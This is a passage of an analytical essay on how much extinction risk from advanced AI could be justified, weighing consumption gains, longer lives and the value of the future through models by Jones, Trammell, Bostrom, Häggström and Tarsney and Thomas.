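All the data come from people whose incomes are within a fairly narrow range. Utility might be logarithmic up to ten times today's consumption and then go almost flat. Nobody has observed the choices of a population 2,600 times as rich as Americans are now, so any claim about whether utility has a ceiling is an extrapolation.

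### Goods that nobody has invented yet

The economist Philip Trammell has a deeper objection to using past data. In a talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines a society where horses are the only consumption good. Its economists would find that more horses make people better off, but only up to a limit. But a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. If a single utility function covered both societies, the American's consumption would have to be more than infinite.

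Trammell supposes that everyone in the society has a million horses, so that owning them gives nobody the pleasure of being more important than his neighbours. He still thinks the middle-class American is better off, and that seems right.

In his own model, each good provides limited utility, but total utility is the sum over all goods, so its ceiling is proportional to the number of goods that are different enough not to replace one another. A smartphone in the society of horses raises that ceiling, but a loaf of bread twice the usual size does not, because anyone could have bought two loaves. If inventors never run out of new kinds of goods, there is no limit to how well off one person can be.

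This would also change how we read the estimates of γ. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year and interest rates are 2 percentage points above the rate of impatience. The usual formula gives a γ of 1, which implies no ceiling. But if the range of goods grows by 1 percent a year, consumption of each good grows by only 1 percent, and the true γ at any moment is 2. There is then a ceiling at every moment, but it keeps rising as the range of goods grows. Trammell thinks this may help explain why investors avoid risk as though γ were high but save for a richer future as though it were low.

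New goods also weaken the link between welfare and measured output. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Trammell describes an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People have as much food as before, plus music, but they spend a growing share of their money on music, so measured growth falls towards 1 percent. Conversely, an economy could become thousands of times larger by making more of what people already have enough of, and they would gain very little.

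If AI raised the ceiling in Jones's example from 7 to 14 and made consumption infinite, people would gain 8 instead of 1, and the cutoff would rise from 14 percent to 57 percent. Jones takes this possibility seriously. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones 2026) presents a way to measure welfare that includes the benefit of new goods.

Their method uses the value of a statistical life (VSL), which equals the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the utility of one more dollar. Interest rates show how quickly the utility of a dollar is falling. If people discount future utility by 1 percent a year but the interest rate is 5 percent, a dollar must be losing about 4 percent of its utility each year. The growth rate of lifetime utility is therefore the growth rate of the VSL, plus the rate at which people discount future utility, minus the interest rate. By this measure, lifetime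 utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while applying a fixed utility function to measured consumption gives only about a doubling.

The estimate depends heavily on the interest rate. If the right rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. The timing of the gain is also odd. In the baseline figures from Trammell and Jones's preliminary slides, all of it came before 1980, and lifetime utility then fell by 0.5 percent a year until 2024. People got personal computers, the internet and smartphones during that decline, and such goods should have raised the ceiling.

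Estimates of the value of a statistical life don't clearly support Trammell's model either. The model implies that this value should rise steeply with income among people who can buy the same goods, and more slowly over time as new goods appear. The estimates don't show this pattern. This is a weak test, though, because people in poor countries often can't get the goods that people in rich countries can.

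The best reply to Trammell is that people would keep inventing things without AI, so only the goods that AI adds or brings forward count in its favour. If ordinary invention would have raised utility from 6 to 10 anyway, an AI that raised it to 14 would justify a risk of 4/14, or 29 percent, not 57 percent. Some of the best new goods of the past worked by keeping people alive. Nathan Rothschild, whom Trammell and Jones mention, was enormously rich and died of an infection in 1836. A cure would have been worth a great deal to him, but mainly because he would have lived longer. Trammell has shown that past curvature cannot establish a permanent ceiling, but not how far AI would raise the ceiling. A person would also still have only 24 hours a day in which to enjoy the new goods.

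### Why rich and poor people would choose differently

A poor person has more to gain from extra consumption and, in Jones's model, less to lose by dying. With γ = 2, an American who consumes $20,000 a year, half the average, has a utility of 5 and should accept up to a 29 percent risk of death in exchange for infinite consumption. The average American should accept up to 14 percent. Someone who consumes $400,000 a year has a utility of 6.9 and should accept at most 1.4 percent.

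The model fails for people much poorer than this. At about $5,700 a year utility reaches zero, meaning life would be no better than death, and below that it falls without limit. Billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year and want to go on living, so a function that Jones fitted to the average American cannot describe them.

There is better evidence that v(c) itself is lower in poorer places. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) finds that it has averaged nearly 3 across countries since 1960, half of Jones's figure for the United States today. Suppose an AI offers 10 percent growth at a 2 percent annual risk of extinction. In Jones's model, the United States should never use it, but a country where a year of life is worth three years of consumption should run it for about four years if γ is 2, accepting a total extinction risk of about 8 percent.

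This disagreement would largely disappear if the income elasticity of the VSL were exactly 1 everywhere. A year of life would be worth the same number of years' consumption to everyone, and rich and poor would accept the same risk for the same percentage gain. When the OECD analysed groups of low- and middle-income countries separately, it found elasticities between about 1.2 and 2.1, which suggests that v(c) rises as poor countries get richer. The size of the difference is uncertain because the estimates for each group vary widely with the method.

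Poorer people should not necessarily favour building AI quickly, even if they would accept more risk for the same gain. Living standards in the United States are about 50 times those in the least developed countries, so people in those countries could become many times richer using existing technology, with no added risk of extinction. Also, if the gains from AI stayed in the countries that built it, poor people elsewhere would face the same chance of dying as everyone else and get nothing in return.

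## Longer lives as a benefit of AI

Extra consumption is worth little to someone whose utility is near its ceiling, but an AI that cured cancer and heart disease would also give her more years to enjoy what she has. Jones describes such gains as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Both change a person's chance of being alive next year, so they can be compared without knowing how much she values being richer.

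Suppose a woman has a 1 percent chance of dying each year. An AI halves that to 0.5 percent but adds a 0.3 percent yearly chance of killing everyone. Her total risk falls from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, and her life expectancy rises from 100 years to 125. If she cares only about her own survival, she should accept the AI, whatever her γ and however rich she is.

### What halving the death rate is worth

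Jones adds this benefit to his second model, the one-time choice of whether to adopt AI. In it, AI lowers the annual death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the risk cutoffs.

| Curvature γ | 10 percent growth, same death rate | 10 percent growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 percent | 57.2 percent | 95.1 percent |
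| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29.0 percent | 30.4 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 26.9 percent |

At γ = 2 and 3, most of the cutoff now comes from longer life and does not depend on curvature. The planner discounts later years by 1 percent for impatience plus the death rate, so when the death rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the total rate falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. One unit of utility a year, forever, is worth 1/0.02, or 50 units, at 2 percent and 1/0.015, or 66.7 units, at 1.5 percent. Longer life alone therefore justifies a risk of up to 1 − 50/66.7, or 25 percent. If AI abolished ordinary death, this limit would rise only to 50 percent, because the planner would still discount later years for impatience.

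Discounting the future less usually makes the planner more cautious, but it has the opposite effect when AI lengthens lives. When Jones lowers the total discount rate to 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, the cutoff for infinite consumption rises to about 91 percent at γ = 2 and 3. The cutoff rises because taking half a percentage point off a rate of 0.55 percent makes the future eleven times as valuable, while taking it off a rate of 2 percent makes the future only a third more valuable.

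Part of that gain comes from extra people, because Jones holds the birth rate constant and fewer deaths then mean faster population growth forever. He therefore gives a second example, in which the population doubles once and then stays level. N people are born each year, each lives for LE years at a utility of u(c) a year, and the planner does not discount at all. Expected welfare is:

W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

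Doubling life expectancy doubles welfare if humanity survives, so a utilitarian should accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve it. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, but if humanity survives, they would all live twice as long.

The example assumes there is room for twice as many people. If limited land or resources kept the population constant, births would have to halve and the total number of years lived would stay the same, so the same utilitarian should accept no risk for longer lives.

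Jones also assumes that the death rate never falls without AI. If ordinary medicine would have halved it in 50 years anyway, AI only brings the gain forward. Counting only the added life, the cutoff would then drop from 25 to about 16 percent with Jones's usual discounting, and from 91 to about 22 percent with the very low discount rate. In the steady-state example it would drop almost to zero, because 50 years of longer lives are negligible compared with an endless future.

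Jones mentions another reason for lower cutoffs. His planner treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, but many people think the chance of extinction is worse. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) suggests that this is because extinction would also destroy human history, heritage and whatever the future might have held, and because people can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but not if the children die too.

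### Bostrom's surgery comparison

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed case that longer lives could justify a large risk. His argument surprised many readers because his earlier work had done much to make people take extinction seriously. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that might kill a patient who will soon die without it, whereas some opponents compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes.

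He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy as long as:

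(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The cutoff is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, making 60 in all, the cutoff would be about 33 percent.

The calculation assumes that the only options are to launch now or never, that the treatments work at once, that every year of life is equally valuable, that nothing else would extend life, and that everyone gets the treatments. If only a tenth of people got them, the average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the cutoff would still be 77 percent, even though the other nine tenths would take the risk without gaining any life expectancy.

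### When to launch

Bostrom spends most of the paper on how long to wait, rather than on whether to launch now or never. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but in his basic model 2.5 percent of people die each year in the meantime. Another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than it lowers a person's chance of living to see a successful launch.

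Suppose the risk is 50 percent now and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points of risk. A person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, but the launch would have succeeded only half the time, so her expected loss from waiting is about 1.25 points. She should keep waiting until the yearly reduction in risk equals the yearly loss, which takes 9.4 years and brings the risk down to about 19 percent. If the risk halves every year, the best wait is only 3.9 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it falls by just 1 percent a year, she should launch immediately, because a year of waiting removes only half a point of risk, less than the 1.25 points she loses.

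Bostrom then adds three complications, each on top of the last. The table shows how each one changes the cutoff when safety never improves and the best wait in the example above. The cutoffs follow from his formulas, and he reports the waits himself.

| Assumptions | Cutoff if safety never improves | Best wait if a 50 percent risk falls by a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97 percent | 9.4 years |
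| People discount later years by 3 percent a year | 44 percent | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is also twice as good | 72 percent | 6.7 years |
| Each added year is also worth less than the one before | 61 percent | 8.4 years |

Discounting lowers the 97 percent figure the most. At 3 percent a year, the expected 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years of life today, and the expected 40 years are worth about 18. A life 35 times as long is therefore less than twice as valuable, and the cutoff falls to 44 percent. It is hard to say whether 3 percent is reasonable. The rate reflects only impatience, since the model counts the chance of dying separately. At 1.5 percent, the cutoff would be 61 percent.

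The last row reflects a common aversion to risk. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, although their life expectancy would be the same. Health economists who ask people to choose between lives of different lengths typically find that the value people place on a life rises with its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. Bostrom uses 0.74, which means a person would accept the coin flip only if winning made her remaining life at least about two and a half times as long.

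Larger benefits from advanced AI do not always justify launching it sooner. If a person discounts the future at 3 percent a year and the risk of a failed launch falls by a tenth each year, she should wait whenever that risk is above about 34 percent, even if life after a successful launch would be infinitely good. The better that life would be, the more she wants to survive to have it, and when the risk is above 34 percent, she is more likely to have it if she waits.

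Giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch of advanced AI. The old and the sick may not survive a delay, and the poor and miserable have less to lose. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger, so their age does not seem to favour waiting.

The pace of safety work may also change over time. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study it instead of guessing what it will be like. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year or less after that. If such a system existed today with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If it were five years away, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift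 to harbor, slow to berth", would be to get there as fast as possible and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

The phrase suggests more caution than the model supports. In that scenario, launching is best under the model once the pause has reduced the risk from 50 percent to about 26 percent. The case for hurrying also depends on the burst of safety progress, whose size and timing Bostrom chose for illustration. If researchers learned little from having the finished system, there would be less reason to rush towards it.

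He also considers tests that let people launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the same scenario, when nobody knows the initial risk, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. The tests help so little partly because Bostrom assumes they are infrequent and too weak to distinguish reliably between a 10 and a 20 percent risk.

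Bostrom says none of this supports a particular policy. A badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead time for extra precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

### Who and what the calculation leaves out

The most common objection is to the person-affecting premise. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, they should have staked humanity's survival on any decent chance of living for centuries, and we might not be here. Bostrom replies that he does not hold the view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and that its implications are worth exploring. He adds that governments already spend far more on their living citizens than on people who will live centuries from now.

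That is a fair defence of writing the paper, but the conclusion goes further by calling surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that this holds only if future people don't count. Other people survive when a patient dies in surgery, whereas advanced AI could kill everyone.

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can be read as the fraction of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. On that reading, certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years is as good as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first option monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should think the second is worse, since the first leaves 240 million people to carry on. He answers that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that choosing people to kill may be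 wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not. The second answer works only for someone who thinks things other than outcomes matter, and the models count only outcomes.

Living people also care about the future. Bostrom expects concern for relatives roughly to cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. But he concedes that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis, which he has put off. Even a weak wish of this kind changes the result a lot. In his basic model, with a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, a person who cares only about her own lifespan should wait about nine years and launch at a 32 percent risk. If she would give up a tenth of her life expectancy for the sake of later generations, she should wait about 22 years and launch at 16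 percent.

Bostrom accepts that his case would also be weaker if people could live much longer without superintelligence. In his example, if a treatment that slows age-related decline by 90 percent were expected within five years, most people could wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of death than they now face by waiting ten. In the scenario with the burst of safety progress and an initial risk of 80 percent, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best pause at 6.3 years with today's death rate. The best pause rises to 18 years if the death rate falls to one in 1,400 without superintelligence, and to 34 if people also discount the future at 1.5 percent instead of 3.

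But Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although he estimates almost everything else under several assumptions. He notes that progress against ageing has been slow and that new medicines need long trials before they reach most of the world. He also thinks weaker AI might speed up the research, and sees this as a reason for any pause to come as late as possible. One could equally conclude that society should use those weaker systems to work on ageing before building stronger ones. Yampolskiy's proposal to build only narrow systems depends on those systems being good enough at this research.

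The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He calls the person-affecting restriction "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown recommendations that others will take at face value. He also objects that the models measure people's wellbeing and ignore most of their preferences. He argues that an average person would not accept a 95 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, nor a 20 percent chance, nor even a 1 percent chance.

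Häggström cites no survey, but he is probably right that many people would refuse. Their reasons are less clear. If a woman refuses a 1 percent risk for a 1,400-year life, and only her own years matter to her, she must believe that her next 40 years already contain 99 percent of the value she could get from any lifespan. It seems more likely that she doubts the promise or is thinking of her children.

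Häggström's strongest complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Bostrom has answered a similar criticism by saying that the patient does make the final decision in surgery, but that a calculation can inform the choice whoever makes it. He also doubts that any legitimate process will decide the matter in practice. Neither point fully justifies the comparison with surgery. A heart patient risks only his own life, and another patient with the same disease can refuse the operation. One group's decision to build superintelligence commits everyone else to the risk, including healthy people with decades left to live.

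### Whether added years keep their value

Longer life isn't subject to the ceiling on consumption, but it could have its own. That depends partly on the death rate that would remain if medicine cured ageing. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If those rates applied at every age, life expectancy would be between 1,250 and 2,000 years. Halving the remaining death rate would double life expectancy, so lifespan has no fixed maximum unless some deaths are impossible to prevent.

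The risk of later catastrophes would then matter much more. If something had a 0.1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, a person with 40 years left would lose about a year and a half of life expectancy, while a person with 1,400 years left would lose more than 800 years.

The value of longer lives also depends on whether the eight-hundredth year is worth as much as the eightieth. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. This view would reduce the value of a successful AI launch and give more weight to the young, who have yet to live those 70 years and so would prefer to wait. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks people confuse being old with being ill, lonely and in pain. He cites a 1998 study in which Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would trade for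 excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The patients clearly valued their time, but they were not asked about living for centuries.

The next table compares four ways of valuing years of life for someone with 40 years left, assuming their life would get longer but no better. The fourth column uses Bostrom's power of 0.74. The last column uses an invented function, 1 − e^(−t/100) for t years, which has a ceiling of 1.

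| Life expectancy after success | Every year counts equally | 3 percent discounting | Value rises with a power of 0.74 | Value levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33 percent | 15 percent | 26 percent | 27 percent |
| 80 years | 50 percent | 23 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| 400 years | 90 percent | 41 percent | 82 percent | 66 percent |
| 1,400 years | 97 percent | 44 percent | 93 percent | 67 percent |
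| Unlimited | 100 percent | 45 percent | 100 percent | 67 percent |

The last two columns are almost identical for a life of 60 or 80 years. For an unlimited life, the justified risk is anything short of certain death in one column and at most 67 percent in the other. Power functions usually fit people's answers better than functions with a ceiling, but nobody has experienced a life long enough to tell the two apart, so a claim about the ceiling is an extrapolation, as it is for consumption. Unlike consumption at γ = 2, though, longer life justifies a large risk to a person's own life even if there is a ceiling, because 40 years is such a small part of what she could have.

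Discounting future years limits the benefit of a longer life, whichever function is right. At 3 percent a year, an endless life is worth about 33 undiscounted years, so 1,400 years already provides 98 percent of the possible benefit.

Added years may hold their value better than added consumption, because a longer life would give a rich person more days to enjoy new kinds of goods. If inventors kept creating new things worth doing, she would be less likely to run out of them. If she did run out, and could choose to stop life-extending treatment, the total value of her life would level off but need not fall.

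## How large a loss human extinction would be

The better a person's remaining life would be, the more she loses by dying now, and the same is true of humanity. If extinction is bad because of what it prevents, the loss cannot be greater than the value of the best future it could prevent, so any limit on how good the future can be also limits how bad extinction can be.

If ending all disease and poverty forever would be a finite good, then losing a future that contained those things would be a finite loss. The popular claim that AI's benefits are bounded while its harms are not is therefore false in its strict form, at least when the harm is extinction.

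### What remains of the asymmetry

Let B be the value of the best future anyone could achieve with AI, and V the expected value of the future without it. Extinction is given a value of zero, on the assumption that no outcome is worse. The gain from an AI that worked perfectly, G, is B − V, and the loss from extinction, L, is V. The highest acceptable chance of extinction, G/(G + L), is therefore 1 − V/B.

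| Share of the best possible value expected without AI (V/B) | Loss from extinction, as a multiple of the possible gain | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.01 | 99 percent |
| 50 percent | 1 | 50 percent |
| 86 percent | 6 | 14 percent |
| 99 percent | 99 | 1 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 999 | 0.1 percent |

The third row is the average American in Jones's model at γ = 2, with a utility of 6 under a ceiling of 7. In the last row, the loss is a thousand times the gain, which is enough to justify great caution. But because the loss is finite, a small enough risk is still acceptable. Someone with the utilities in the last row should accept a one-in-a-million risk of extinction for a perfect AI, while someone who thought the loss infinite and the gain finite should refuse it.

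V depends on how people expect the future to go, so two people who agree about how good life is today can disagree about V. One may expect ordinary progress to deliver most of AI's potential benefits within a century or two, while the other expects stagnation or nuclear war. If humanity had an even chance of destroying itself without AI, V could be at most half of B, so the loss from an AI catastrophe could not exceed the possible gain.

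### The price of the lives of people now alive

The narrowest measure of the loss counts only people who already exist. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, use the value of a statistical life to convert deaths into lost consumption. They value a life at seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime, about the middle of the published estimates. At γ = 2, one death is as bad as a permanent 88 percent cut in that person's consumption. A pandemic that killed 5 percent of the population, roughly as deadly as the influenza of 1918, would be as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 26 percent.

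The method works for pandemics because each person's chance of dying is small. Applied to extinction, it would imply that killing everyone is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 88 percent. That cut would leave the average American with about $5,000 a year, which is plainly better than death. The formula also reduces the loss somewhat to account for what the dead leave to their heirs, but after extinction nobody would inherit anything.

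Adding up the value of every life does not work either. Martin and Pindyck calculate that the lives of all Americans would come to about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times the present value of everything the country will produce in the next 40 years. Americans could not pay that much to save themselves. The same limit applies to one person. In a study Martin and Pindyck cite, Hugonnier and colleagues put the value of a statistical life at $8.4 million but found that people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death, because they cannot pay more than they have.

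The compensation people would need to accept a risk differs from the size of the loss, and it can be infinite even when the loss is finite. In Jones's model at γ = 2, the average American should accept a 1 percent risk of death in return for about 6 percent more consumption for life. For a 10 percent risk she would need three times her present consumption, and for a 14 percent risk 43 times. Above one in seven, no amount would be enough, because extra consumption can add at most 1 unit of utility, though she still has only 6 units to lose. So the claim that no sum could compensate for extinction may show that the benefits of wealth are bounded, but it does not show that the loss is unbounded.

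### What it is worth paying to reduce the risk

Valuing small changes in risk avoids most of these problems. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI and calculates how much society should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's yearly output per person.

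In his model, there is a single chance of extinction at the end of a period, normally ten years. Money spent on safety during that period lowers the chance, but each further dollar achieves less:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here x is spending, δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, φ is the largest share of that risk that money could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ is one half, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. The baseline also assumes that people care only about their own lives and that γ is 2.

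The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows how the results change when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 percent |
| Risk of 0.5 percent without spending | 8.3 percent |
| Risk of 2 percent without spending | 23.2 percent |
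| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 percent |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 percent |
| People also value a future population as large as today's | 29.5 percent |

For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. He does not claim this was the right amount.

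Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, but zero in 33 percent, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. The effectiveness of the spending is the weakest input. Jones chose a wide range for it because nobody has measured how much a given amount of money reduces the risk.

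The calculation does not require any concern for future generations, but including them changes the result a great deal. By Jones's equations, if the future were worth a thousand times as much as the lives of people now alive, society should spend about 77 percent of its output on safety. At a million times as much, it should spend more than 98 percent. In both cases the risk would still be about 0.5 percent, compared with 0.67 percent in the baseline, because spending cannot reduce it further. Placing a very high value on the future would therefore require people alive today to give up most of their output for little extra safety. If so much were at stake, it would make more sense to ask whether to build the AI at all, but the model assumes that it is built.

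### Discounting the future

Economists usually include later generations by adding up all future welfare at a discount. If the world's welfare stayed at its present level, the future would be worth 50 years of that welfare at a discount rate of 2 percent a year, and 1,000 years at 0.1 percent. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, notes that the British government's Stern Review of climate change used 0.1 percent a year to allow for the chance of extinction. Over a century, that adds up to a risk of 9.5 percent.

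Discounting keeps the loss finite only if total welfare grows more slowly than the discount rate. If welfare grows at 1 percent a year and the discount rate is 2 percent, the future is worth 100 years of welfare at its present level. If welfare grew at 2 percent forever, the total would be infinite. Total welfare could not grow that fast forever if resources were finite and each person's welfare had a ceiling, because finite resources limit the number of people.

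Discounting also gives later benefits and losses less weight. At 2 percent a year, a cure for cancer that AI produced in 2040 would keep most of its value, while the loss of everyone who would have been born in the year 3000 would count for almost nothing.

### Astronomical waste

The total view, without discounting, gives by far the largest figures. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its roughly 10¹³ stars could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

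Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use their resources for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total, while one percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it. Reducing the risk by one point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, an AI that brought space settlement forward by ten years would justify an added risk of at most one in 100 million.

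Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction rather than the loss from delay, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* page points out. The loss from extinction is many orders of magnitude larger, which is the point of Bostrom's comparison.

The comparison also gives a consistent version of the asymmetry, in which the future could be extremely good but AI contributes little to it because AI only makes it start sooner. This version requires that humanity would reach that future without AI. Suppose people have a 50 percent chance of reaching it without AI and would have a 90 percent chance once they had safe AI. Building AI would then justify an extinction risk of up to 44 percent. The number of future lives does not affect this limit, because it multiplies the expected value of both options equally. The limit depends on how likely humanity is to reach the same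 future by a safer route, which *Astronomical Waste* does not estimate.

Bostrom's 2003 paper estimated that, for someone who counts only existing people, extinction would mean the loss of about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people then alive. He considered this loss comparable to those from poverty and disease, and therefore not a reason to put safety above everything else. He added that if those people might live long enough to share in the settlement of space, they would have to balance safety against speed. He developed the same idea 23 years later by comparing AI with surgery.

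In a 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction could prevent. If a billion people were alive on Earth at any given time for another billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. If people spread through the reachable universe, there could be at least 10³² lives of a hundred years each, or at least 10⁵² if minds ran on computers. Bostrom concludes that, even using the smallest figure, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives.

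He illustrates what the larger numbers imply with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. If only people now alive count, the deaths of the first 99 percent are 99 times as bad as the deaths of the last 1 percent. If 10¹⁶ future lives count too, and the survivors of the smaller war would eventually recover, the deaths of the last 1 percent are more than a million times as bad as those of the first 99 percent, because they also prevent those future lives.

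All these totals are finite. Bostrom describes the available energy as a hard limit on what any civilisation can produce, and he sets aside the possibility of infinite value. So under known physics, extinction is a bounded loss even on the total view, though the bound is far too high to constrain any practical decision.

The totals also depend on giving lives in the distant future close to full weight. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but the rate would have to be low. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, 10³² lives that began 100,000 years from now would together count for less than one life today.

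### When the world's total value has a ceiling

Some philosophers reject the total view because they think each extra person adds less value than the one before. On a variable value view, the value of a population is its average wellbeing multiplied by a number that grows with its size but never exceeds a limit. On an average view, only average wellbeing counts. If either view is right, the gains from a very large future should level off.

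Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that this levelling off disappears if the universe holds enough other beings whom our choices do not affect. As this background population grows, both kinds of view come to rank outcomes by a simple sum, in which each added person contributes her wellbeing minus the background average.

On the average view, if many other beings exist or have existed, doubling the number of future people almost doubles the value they add. Suppose 10²⁰ beings exist elsewhere or existed in the past, with an average wellbeing of 0, and humanity's future would add 10¹⁷ people with a wellbeing of 2. Those people would raise the average from 0 to about 0.002, and twice as many would raise it to about 0.004. The average can never pass 2, but humanity is too small a part of the whole to bring it near that limit. Without those other beings,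 the first 10¹⁷ people would bring the average almost to 2, and doubling their number would add almost nothing.

The next table uses Tarsney and Thomas's illustrative numbers, in which 10 billion people are alive now with a wellbeing of 1. The middle column gives their result for how much better it is to avoid extinction than to raise those people's wellbeing to 1.5. The last column is a further calculation from the same numbers, comparing the loss from extinction with the gain from doubling the future population.

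| Background population | Value of avoiding extinction, as a multiple of the value of improving present lives | Loss from extinction, as a multiple of the gain from doubling the future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 20 million |
| 10¹³ | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 40 million | 1 |

If there is no background population, the ceiling on value means that extinction would remove far more value than a larger future would add, but extinction is only twice as important as a moderate improvement in present lives. If the background population is 10²⁰, extinction matters enormously, but doubling the size of the future would add as much value as extinction would remove. For background populations between these two, extinction matters a great deal and a larger future adds little, so the case for caution is strongest.

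The answer therefore depends on whether the background population is larger than humanity's possible future population. The paper's most conservative count includes only past mammals, weighted by lifespan and number of brain cells, and comes to about 2 × 10¹³. Counting every past vertebrate equally gives 5 × 10²⁰. That is larger than a future population of 10¹⁷ people, but far smaller than one of 10³². If the future held 10³² people, gains would still level off unless the universe contained a great many other civilisations.

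Someone who holds a variable value or average view could reply that only people who might exist in the future should count, which would exclude most of the background population. Tarsney and Thomas answer that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. They also show that two people who follow this rule at different times, with the same information, could bring about an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have achieved.

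One uncomfortable consequence of the theorem is that human extinction would count as an improvement if other civilisations were much happier than our descendants would be, because adding our descendants would lower the average. The paper compares only outcomes that are certain to happen. It leaves open how these views should treat a chance of extinction, so it does not give an acceptable level of risk. It also concerns the number of people, so it does not affect any limit on how much one person can benefit from wealth.

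### Whether extinction is bad beyond the welfare lost

Some philosophers think extinction would be bad for reasons other than the lives it would prevent. Bostrom quotes Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. The project includes science, the arts, the pursuit of a better society and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Bostrom adds that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. On these views, ending humanity would be wrong even if future lives would hold little happiness.

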